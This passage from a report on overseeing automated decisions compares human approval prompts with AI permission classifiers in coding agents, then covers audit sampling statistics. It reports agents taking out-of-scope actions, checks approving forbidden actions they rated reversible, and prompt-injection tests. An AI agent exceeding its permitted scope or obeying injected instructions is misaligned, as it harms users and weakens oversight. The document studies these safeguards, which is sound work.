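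The figures from OpenAI are more lopsided. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, programmers would have answered 720 prompts to stop those seven actions. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. Auto-review may also have approved some actions that it should have denied.

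A high approval rate is weak evidence that the requested actions are safe, because people who don't read the prompts approve dangerous ones too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment reported in the same article, paid testers rejected only 13.6 per cent of plainly dangerous commands. If ordinary users did no better, they could approve 97 per cent of prompts even if a fifth were dangerous.

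When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of them probably prefer a different design, but the rejections suggest that people contribute more when they judge a plan than when they judge single commands.

The main objection to the first premise is that rare errors can be expensive. In one incident inside Anthropic, the classifier blocked commands that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. If each of the seven actions that Auto-review denied would have cost $5,000 to repair, a programmer who caught all seven would save $35,000. At half a minute per prompt, answering all 720 prompts would take six hours, which would be well worth the time.

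### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who face many similar requests to stop reading them. To try to measure it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent among testers who met the command early in a session and about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

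Programmers describe the same decline in their own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time, a fifth said they approved requests by default, and fewer than half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said the requests were all alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

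Many users avoid approval prompts. In Claude Code, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched permission checks off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. A firm that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with no check on some of its riskiest work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. It attributes 80 of these to users who had let the agent act without prompts.

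Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results, because they missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomised how late the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Poor approval prompts may be another cause. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show little more than a raw command on a single line. Among the reports of mishandled files, 31 involved prompts that showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

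People did much better in an experiment with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in a plain-language prompt. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of these, over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

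The two results are hard to compare because Yan's participants saw far fewer prompts, and more than a third of those prompts should have been refused. But the results do show that inattention depends on how common the errors are and how the prompt presents them.

Asking less often, with better prompts, is therefore an alternative to dropping approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests pile up, and finds that safety is greatest when the agent refers only some of its actions to a person. This result is calculated, not tested on people, and Yan's results offer it little support. In Yan's second group, a model screened out eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group blocked 54 per cent of those seven, no better than the group who saw all 18 actions. Perhaps a session of 18 actions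 is too short for the number of prompts to matter.

### People compared with classifiers

Any automated check has to trade false alarms against misses. For example, an early version of auto mode used a classifier with two stages. The first was fast and cautious, and the second reasoned at length about whatever the first had flagged. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

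| Version of the check | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but more than doubled the share of harmful actions that got through. Because the test included only 52 harmful actions, the true miss rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote at the time that for somebody who approves every action carefully, the change is "arguably a regression".

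The August 2026 study compared a later version of the classifier with people who were less careful. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two, the classifier or the person, caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
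| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, because they caught just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They were also less likely to catch a command that the classifier had missed (5 per cent) than one it had blocked (15 per cent), perhaps because some commands are hard for both to identify as harmful.

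Three features of the experiment favour the software. The testers did not own the code, so a mistake would not have harmed them, whereas a programmer whose own database is at risk may read more closely. The commands were plainly dangerous, which suits a classifier trained to look for danger. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent suggests that the classifier did not do this, but that rate comes from a different version and different work.

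Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

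Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the two percentages do not give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose the safety systems flag one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, because agents in auto mode work for longer. Serious unintended harm would then occur in about six of every 100,000 manual sessions and seven of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, making auto mode slightly riskier. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and those with the most delicate work may have kept manual approval.

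OpenAI has not published a comparison of Auto-review with people. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on artificial cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings, and it denied 90.3 per cent of them. They also tested it on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1 per cent. The second result shows that Auto-review seldom blocks what users would allow, but it is weaker evidence of safety because the test counts the users' approvals as correct.

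An independent test gave much worse results for both products. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with vague instructions. One task was to delete old files belonging to a range of work tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include this limit. Yang and colleagues recorded every action outside the permitted scope and whether the product's check approved it. They then submitted the same actions to the checks again, with and without a sentence stating the limits.

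| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Approved during the task | Approved when resubmitted | Approved with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 80% | 20% |

When the requests were vague, the checks were about as likely to block a permitted action as a forbidden one. Using a more capable OpenAI model for the checks in Codex did not solve the problem. It approved 82 of the 84 forbidden actions, while the usual model approved 77 on the same requests. Stating the limits helped far more, and it also reduced the share of permitted actions that the checks blocked, from between 10 and 42 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted a forbidden action.

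The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous and the samples are small, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. Yang and colleagues also did not test people. But a programmer who asked for old files to be deleted knows whose files they meant, which the classifier can only infer. Even an inattentive approver has that advantage. Two-thirds of the programmers who answered the survey's permission questions said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task.

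The third premise therefore holds best for actions that would be dangerous no matter who asked for them, and is doubtful for actions that are wrong only because of an unwritten rule. So before software takes over the approvals, the refund desk needs to write down every rule about who may receive a refund, including rules that staff follow without thinking.

Auto mode also has to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this with 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models that ran in auto mode. The classifier explains only a little of this result, because an average of 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. In the same test, Auto-review made a larger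 difference for an OpenAI model, reducing the share of successful attacks from 19.03 per cent with unrestricted access to 5.83 per cent.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But Willison notes that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Such a limit works even if no person or machine recognises a bad action.

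Neither company claims more than its figures support. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### A verdict without a number

Unlike the refund desk's system, Auto mode and Auto-review answer yes or no, and neither company publishes a confidence score with the answer. Some grading does happen inside the products. Yang and colleagues mention approval thresholds within Claude Code, and Codex grades both the risk of an action and how well the user has authorised it, using levels such as low, medium and high.

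A business that buys these products therefore cannot check whether their confidence is calibrated, plot errors against coverage, or choose a threshold that suits its own error limit. It must accept the supplier's balance between false alarms and misses, which may be wrong for its work. A hospital's software team, for example, might tolerate 850 false alarms in 10,000 actions to have fewer misses.

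The missing number also limits how well the products can share work with people. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. To follow that advice, a system has to report when it is uncertain.

At least one research system combines features of approval beforehand and review afterwards by checking an agent's command after it runs but before its effects become permanent. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a model receives a report of the command's effects, allows or blocks the command, and gives a confidence score and a short reason. The system keeps the results only if the model allows them. This approach suits changes to files better than payments or emails, which take effect elsewhere as soon as they are sent.

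### Finding and undoing what gets through

Auto mode already relies on the fourth premise, because it assumes that programmers can review edits inside the project folder later and so allows them without a check. Most agent actions do seem to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8 per cent of a sample of nearly a million single actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made this estimate from individual actions, without access to the whole job. At that rate, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have 80 irreversible actions a day.

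A reversible error also does damage for as long as nobody notices it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing an agent's output does not reliably reveal its errors, so people have to supervise the work as it happens. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, provide evidence that such review is unreliable. In their experiment, 36 programmers often missed defects in an agent's finished code while feeling confident about it, although they readily spotted failures that set off a visible warning. The case for live supervision is harder to accept, because it demands the same sustained attention that the permission prompts wore out. Mitchell and colleagues recognise this and propose remedies such as deliberate pauses at important points and regular rotation of supervisors.

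An automated check can be more lenient when it treats an action as reversible. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs in which the limits were stated, Codex's check rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, then approved 16 of them. In 15 of those cases, its stated reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited in scope or small in scale. Someone else would have to find these errors afterwards, and the check had no information about whether anyone would review the actions.

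Review afterwards also depends on the log. When Salerno and colleagues asked what programmers wanted from their coding agents, 58 per cent chose lasting information or audit logs, and one interviewee wanted to see every command that the agent ran.

### Where the saved time goes

The fifth premise is about management, and the evidence for it is thin. Business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for the shared code. Anthropic presents this as a benefit, though the increase may partly reflect which users chose to adopt auto mode. But it suggests that programmers used at least some of the time they saved to produce more code. If a team has to review 25 per cent more pull requests in the same number of hours, each one gets a fifth less time on average.

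There is some evidence that experienced users change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which was done before auto mode became the default, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

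Users' reasons for interrupting fit that interpretation only loosely. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Users were mostly steering the work, which is useful but different from looking for harmful actions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more steering anyway.

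Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, but should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The findings on approval fatigue support the first part of this advice. However, Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because programmers can run it and see whether it works. Checking a legal or medical decision may take as much expertise as making it, so an organisation in those fields cannot assume that its staff would step in at the right moment.

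As in radiology and code review, people may also lose skills that they need for the hard cases. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are when it fails. In *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece published by the World Economic Forum, the technology executive Tony Bader similarly warns that employees who keep accepting a machine's output may lose the expertise to recognise an exception. This is a real drawback of removing people from routine decisions, but keeping them as approvers may not avoid it, because someone who clicks through hundreds of prompts a day and catches one in 20 dangerous commands doesn't get much practice either.

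At the refund desk, checking the 7,000 automated claims beforehand would take about 467 hours a week, while auditing 350 of them afterwards takes about 23 hours, or 5 per cent of that time. But skipping the earlier checks saves time whether or not anyone does the audit, so a manager under pressure to cut costs can cut the audit's 23 hours as well.

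## Which decisions to audit and how many

What the refund desk can learn from auditing 350 automated claims a week depends first on how it picks them.

### Random and targeted audits

In a random audit, every automated decision has a known chance of selection. If that chance is the same for every decision, the sample differs from the full set of automated decisions only by luck, and its share of errors is an estimate of the automated error rate. In a targeted audit, reviewers check decisions that look suspicious or costly, such as refunds to new accounts or claims that scored just above the threshold. They find more errors per hour this way, but the share of errors in a targeted sample is not an estimate of the overall automated error rate.

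Auditing hard cases can give a very different figure from auditing a representative sample. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) checked how often an automatic scorer's positive verdicts were right. The figure was 67 per cent on 81 hard cases and 96 per cent (23 of 24) in a representative sample. Under another test condition, the gap was only 11 percentage points, so an organisation can't use a standard correction to convert one figure into the other. The samples were small, and the margins of error often overlapped.

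Laboratories that screen cervical smears have worked with this distinction for decades. A technician examines a slide of cells for cancer or precancerous changes. If the technician misses them, the patient is wrongly reassured and may be treated late. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), guidance from the US public health agency, explains that only a random recheck of negative slides can measure how often a laboratory misses abnormal ones. A focused recheck helps find problems with particular staff or practices. The guidance includes results from a state laboratory that did both.

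| Negative slides rechecked | Share with a missed abnormality |
|---|---|
| Random sample from one year | 0.7% |
| All slides from high-risk patients in one year | 1.5% |
| Slides from the five years before a patient's diagnosis of a serious lesion or cancer | 13.6% |

The look-back found a missed abnormality in about one slide in seven, compared with one in 143 in the random sample. A laboratory that reported the look-back figure as its error rate would make the rate look 19 times as high as it is.

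US regulations require both kinds of check. Under the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a laboratory must recheck at least 10 per cent of the cases that its technicians read as negative, chosen at random but including some from high-risk patients. It must finish this recheck before it reports the results, so the recheck is not strictly a retrospective audit. The laboratory must also do a retrospective look-back when a patient has a serious abnormality, re-examining any negative slides it still holds from that patient's previous five years.

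### Slides that nobody read

Cervical screening also had an early automated tier. The AutoPap 300 QC machine scored slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record dates the machine's first approval to September 1995. At that stage, it only chose which negative slides people should read again.

*The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials* (Patten, Lee and colleagues, 1997) tested this on 14,914 slides at six centres. The 10 per cent of slides with the highest scores contained missed cases at three to five times the rate of a random 10 per cent. But they contained only 35 per cent of all the missed cases, and 52 per cent of those with at least a low-grade lesion, so a laboratory that rechecked only the slides the machine selected would not find the rest.

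In May 1998, the regulator approved AutoPap for the first reading too. According to the approval statement, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the machine could mark up to 25 per cent of slides as needing no further review, and it picked at least 15 per cent for a second manual review. Laboratories were not to use it on slides they had designated as high-risk. Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani (2011), in *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, confirm that laboratories archived slides in the lowest group without reading them. In a later version, the 15 per cent of negative slides that ranked highest received the second review.

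Rechecks of this kind are the wrong way to learn about the unread slides, because the machine ranks those slides lowest. The federal 10 per cent rule does not seem to cover unread slides either, since it applies to cases "interpreted by individuals". For automated devices, the regulation requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions.

The evidence on the unread slides therefore came from trials. *MAVARIC*, a randomised trial in Manchester by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, found "No Further Review" very reliable. For routine samples, it would have missed fewer than 1 per cent of the moderate or worse precancerous changes and cancers. The trial also found that readers helped by the machine detected 8 per cent fewer of these abnormalities than unaided readers, so the machine was better at setting slides aside than at assisting readers. LabMedica's *automated cervical cancer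 screening technology identifies all clear samples* reports that Britain's screening programme then approved "No Further Review". But because a trial measures the error rate only once, a laboratory needs fresh random rechecks to know whether the figure still holds for its own slides.

### Combining the two by weighting

The refund desk can estimate its error rate and look for problems in one audit if every automated claim has some chance of selection and the log records that chance. Suppose 500 of the 7,000 automated claims come from new accounts, and the system gets 60 of these wrong and 80 of the other 6,500. The retailer audits one in five claims from new accounts and one in 26 of the rest, which keeps the total at 350. The table shows a typical result.

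| | New accounts | Other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated claims | 500 | 6,500 | 7,000 |
| Claims audited | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| Errors found | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Weight of each error | 5 | 26 | |
| Estimated errors | 60 | 78 | 138 |

This audit finds 15 errors, while a plain random audit of the same size would find about seven. Dividing 15 by the 350 claims audited would give an error rate of 4.3 per cent, more than twice the true figure. Weighting each error by the inverse of its chance of selection gives an estimate of 138 errors among 7,000 claims, or 2 per cent. The estimate is unbiased because an error with a one in 26 chance of selection counts as 26 when the auditors draw it and as zero when they don't, which averages to one. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces the method to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz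 and Thompson.

The weighted audit finds about twice as many errors as a plain 5 per cent audit, but its estimate of the total is only slightly more precise. If the software selects each claim independently with probability *p*, each error in the tier adds (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* to the variance of the estimated total. In the plain audit, each of the 140 errors adds 19, so the standard error is about 52 errors. In the weighted audit, the 60 errors among new accounts add 4 each, but the other 80 are in claims that the auditors rarely check, and they add 25 each. Those 80 account for most of the variance, and the standard error is still about 47.

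Auditing the same number of decisions at every confidence level can give a worse accuracy estimate than a simple random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to a large set of exam questions by the model's confidence, then estimated its accuracy from 200 human-checked answers. Checking the same number in every group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, because most answers fell into a few groups and too many checks were used on the small ones. An ungrouped random sample of 200 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Checking each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 points, almost as good as the theoretical best of 2.41.

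Targeting audits based on past errors is also risky because new errors may occur elsewhere. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated this with sets of 4,000 artificial records in which the outcomes had changed but the visible data had not. With about 100 audits, estimates from sampling guided by old errors were typically off by 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. The 95 per cent confidence intervals from targeted sampling contained the true value only 89 per cent of the time. The simulation was deliberately designed to be hard on targeting, but forged photographs at a refund desk could create a similar situation if auditors kept checking new accounts while the forgeries came from old ones.

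A judge model can contribute without making the estimate depend on its accuracy. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an estimator that starts from a model's predictions for every case and corrects them with randomly selected human audits:

estimated errors = sum of all predictions + sum over audited cases of (actual − predicted) ÷ *p*.

Suppose a judge model gives each automated claim a probability of being wrong, and the probabilities add up to 100 for the whole tier. They add up to five for the 350 claims in a plain 5 per cent audit, but the auditors find seven errors. Each audited claim represents 20 in the tier, so the shortfall of two adds 40 to the prediction, giving an estimate of 140 errors. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the retailer fixes the selection probabilities in advance and draws the claims independently.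 When there is a budget for human checks, the paper recommends this approach by default over a panel of judge models alone.

### How many clean audits an error limit needs

Suppose the true error rate is *α*. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − *α*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *α*)^*n*. If that chance is no more than *δ*, a clean audit of *n* decisions supports an error rate below *α* with confidence 1 − *δ*. Solving for *n* gives

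*n* = log(*δ*) ÷ log(1 − *α*), rounded up.

At 95 per cent confidence, *δ* is 0.05. The last column below shows how long the refund desk would need at 350 audits a week.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Time at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 day |
| 2% | 149 | 3 days |
| 1% | 299 | 6 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 20 months |

Dividing three by the error limit gives a rough number of audits needed. Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes about ten times as many audits, so auditing alone becomes impractical when the limit is very small.

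The refund desk gets 2 per cent of its automated claims wrong, so its weekly audit will almost always find at least one error. It should use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead, as it would when certifying a threshold before launch. Seven errors in 350 audits are consistent with a true error rate of up to 3.7 per cent, which is above the desk's limit of 3 per cent. Pooling three weeks of similar results, 21 errors in 1,050 audits, lowers the upper bound to 2.9 per cent. All these figures assume that the auditors' verdicts are correct. When real errors are rare, even a few false alarms can distort the result, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows.

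Besides estimating a rate, the retailer wants the audit to reveal new faults, such as the missing shipping data behind the kettle refund. With a 5 per cent audit, a fault that affects *m* claims a week has a chance of 1 − 0.95^*m* of appearing at least once in that week's sample. The chance is 97 per cent for a fault that affects 70 claims a week, but 40 per cent for one that affects ten. The chance of catching the smaller fault would take about six weeks to reach 95 per cent. To reach 95 per cent in one week, the retailer would have to audit 26 per cent of the automated claims, which would take about 121 hours.

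Targeting can raise or lower these odds. If the ten affected claims all come from new accounts, the weighted audit has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one. If they all come from other accounts, the chance falls to 32 per cent. The chance of recognising the fault may be lower still, because an auditor who sees one bad refund may take it for an isolated mistake.

### Percentages and absolute numbers

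Many organisations audit a fixed percentage of decisions. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, the programme executive Matthew Arthurs argues that this stops working as volume grows. In his example, an insurer introduces AI and its workflow grows from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the review team stays the same size. The insurer cuts its audit from 10 per cent of decisions to 5 per cent, but its paperwork still records a human review process. Arthurs argues that a percentage is meaningful only in relation to the decision it applies to, and that organisations should first settle which decisions AI may make.

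On measurement, the example counts against the objection, because the insurer's audits rise from 100 to 250 a week and the precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of audits. If all 250 audits found no errors, they would rule out an error rate above 1.2 per cent, while 100 could rule out only rates above 3 per cent. The size of the automated tier hardly matters. At a true error rate of 2 per cent, 350 random audits give a standard error of 0.73 percentage points for a tier of 7,000 decisions and 0.75 points for one of 700,000.

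The objection is stronger for individual errors. Suppose the insurer's system is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The audit would catch two of the 20 weekly errors at the old volume and five of 100 at the new one, so the number missed would rise from 18 to 95. The insurer would know its error rate more precisely, but about five times as many customers would be left with an uncorrected mistake. The chance of a fault appearing in the sample would also fall, from 65 to 40 per cent, if it affected ten decisions a week at both volumes. If the fault grew with the volume, to 50 decisions a week, the chance would rise to 92 per cent.

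A growing system often also takes on new kinds of decision, and an average error rate across all of them can hide a high rate in one. An insurer that wants to rule out a 2 per cent error rate separately for claims, renewals and cancellations needs at least 149 audits of each. Arthurs says scrutiny should increase after events such as a new model, a new product or a rise in complaints, regardless of the schedule.

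According to CDC, federal inspectors of cervical screening laboratories rechecked at least 0.1 per cent of a laboratory's annual volume, but never fewer than 100 slides. The minimum prevented very small samples at small laboratories, since 0.1 per cent of 10,000 slides a year is only ten. Even finding no errors in 100 slides only rules out an error rate above about 3 per cent, so the check was suited to finding serious problems.

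Reviewing every decision is seldom an efficient way to measure an error rate. After inspectors found deficiencies at a Rhode Island hospital laboratory in 1993, the hospital started a review of almost 30,000 slides, and the original reading proved correct in 99.4 per cent of cases. A random sample of 1,000 slides would have estimated that rate to within about half a percentage point. But it would have missed nearly all of the 180 or so misread slides, and the patients they came from needed those errors found.

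### Why past audits cannot vouch for the present

An audit measures decisions the system has already made, but the retailer wants to know whether to let it make more. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) examines this problem for payment fraud. In the systems it studies, software approves transactions with low fraud scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts. The bank may not find out that an approved payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it weeks later. The time between making a decision and being able to tell whether it was correct is called label delay.

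Deng proves that no number of past audits can put an upper limit on the present error rate without an assumption about how fast that rate can change. Suppose two banks have identical records of past transactions, scores and audit results. Every payment the software approves today is honest at the first bank and fraudulent at the second, but nobody will discover the fraud until the disputes arrive. A procedure that relies only on these records must treat the two banks alike, so if it certifies the approvals at the first bank, it also certifies them at the second, where the error rate is 100 per cent.

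No real bank expects all its customers to become fraudsters overnight. The proof shows only that a bank's reason for ruling this out must come from outside the audit data. Monitoring the scores for changes is not enough, because both banks have the same scores.

Deng's solution is to state the assumption openly, as an allowance for change. Before looking at the audit errors, the organisation declares the most that the error rate could rise in each period. It then automates a range of scores only if

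upper bound from past audits + allowance per period × average age of the audits ≤ error limit.

The upper bound serves the same purpose as the Clopper–Pearson bound, but its formula stays valid when the risk of error shifts during the audit. The confidence level also accounts for testing many thresholds repeatedly over time. If no range of scores passes, people review every decision.

Ageing evidence raises the number of audits needed. If *ρ* is the total allowance, the formula for clean audits becomes *n* = log(*δ*) ÷ log(1 − (*α* − *ρ*)). With an error limit of 2 per cent and no allowance, 149 clean audits are enough. An allowance of 1 percentage point raises that to 299, and 1.9 points raises it to 2,995. If the allowance is 2 points or more, no number of audits is enough.

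Collecting audits for longer makes the sample larger but older. If results arrive after *d* periods and the organisation pools *W* periods of them, their average age is *d* + (*W* − 1) ÷ 2. The table applies this to the refund desk, using the Clopper–Pearson bound at 95 per cent confidence. It assumes that auditors keep finding seven errors in 350 claims each week, and that the retailer allows for the error rate rising by 0.1 percentage points a week. The desk's error limit is 3 per cent.

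| Weeks pooled | Upper bound from audits | With allowance, no delay | With allowance, four-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 12 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 26 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% |

If auditors can settle each claim immediately, the desk can pool six or twelve weeks of results and stay within its limit. If they have to wait four weeks, for example to see whether the goods come back, no pooling period keeps the desk within its limit, even though the audits are just as good.

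### The audit rate that saves the most work

Every audit of an automated decision takes staff time that automation was supposed to save. Too few audits can take even more staff time, because the organisation then lacks the evidence to automate. Deng looked for a balance between too many audits and too few in three public datasets of online payments, European card payments and bitcoin transactions. The datasets contain no real audits, so Deng simulated audits by hiding the fraud labels and revealing a random selection after a delay. A model trained once, on the earliest data, scored every later transaction.

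For online payments, an audit rate of 10 per cent kept the human workload lowest when fraud was limited to 2 per cent of approved payments and the delay was three days.

| Audit rate | Share of transactions that people review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

The share of cases that people review includes both the transactions that analysts decide and the audits of automated ones. At an audit rate of 5 per cent, the evidence supported less automation, so analysts had more to decide. At 20 and 30 per cent, the audits took up the time. The best rate differed between datasets. With no delay, it was 20 per cent for both the card payments and the bitcoin transactions, and people reviewed 28.4 per cent of the card payments and 39.8 per cent of the bitcoin transactions. Deng tried only four rates, so the best rate may lie between them.

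These are averages, and a team that planned its staffing around them would sometimes be overwhelmed. In Deng's main experiment, people reviewed 46 per cent of the card payments on average, but in at least one hour in 20 they had to review every payment. Deng counts reviews but does not model queues or review times.

Deng also describes one decision in detail. On the first test day for online payments, the software had 6,643 past audits to draw on, which were 15 days old on average and included 85 errors. The observed error rate was 1.3 per cent. With no allowance for change, the upper bound of 1.91 per cent was under the limit, so the range of scores passed. The software approved 2,777 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Of all 2,777 approved payments, 41 (1.5 per cent) turned out to be fraudulent. An allowance of 0.007 percentage points a day would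 have been enough to make the range fail.

A limit on the share of errors does not limit the money lost. Among the automatically approved card payments, the fraudulent share by value was about three times the share by number. Among the bitcoin transactions, the share by value was only about a twenty-fifth of the share by number. A bank that wants to limit losses therefore needs a separate limit on the share of errors by value, which Deng's certificate does not provide.

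### Delay, drift and the failed test

Automation fell sharply when labels took longer to arrive. With a 10 per cent audit of the card payments, some form of automation qualified 25.4 per cent of the time when labels arrived immediately, 12.1 per cent with a three-hour delay and 2.9 per cent with a seven-hour delay. Delays of a few hours matter here because the dataset covers only two days and the test only one. With a 20 per cent audit of the bitcoin transactions, a delay of seven periods cut the automated share from 75.3 to 42.4 per cent.

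Allowing for drift had an even larger effect. The table shows the average share of cases that Deng's procedure automated at each allowance. The column headings give the allowance per period as a percentage of the error limit, so with a 2 per cent limit, a heading of 2.5 per cent means 0.05 percentage points per period.

| Type of case | No allowance | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
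| Online payments | 84.4% | 71.1% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Card payments | 67.4% | 56.5% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 77.9% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Account applications | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

For online payments, a possible rise of 0.05 points a day was enough to end nearly all the automation. The audits were about 15 days old on average, so the total came to roughly 0.75 points, more than a third of the error limit. The rows are not directly comparable, because the error limits differ and a period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments and a month for account applications.

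The last row comes from a separate test on synthetic applications for bank accounts. Deng specified in advance that at an allowance of 10 per cent, the procedure should stop automating and send everything to people. It kept automating 99.2 per cent of the applications, so the test failed in all ten runs. The evidence was only one month old, a single period in that dataset, so the allowance used up just a tenth of the error limit. The failure is consistent with the proof and the formula, but it shows that the collapse in the other rows doesn't always happen, and that an organisation cannot copy another's cut-off for when to stop automating.

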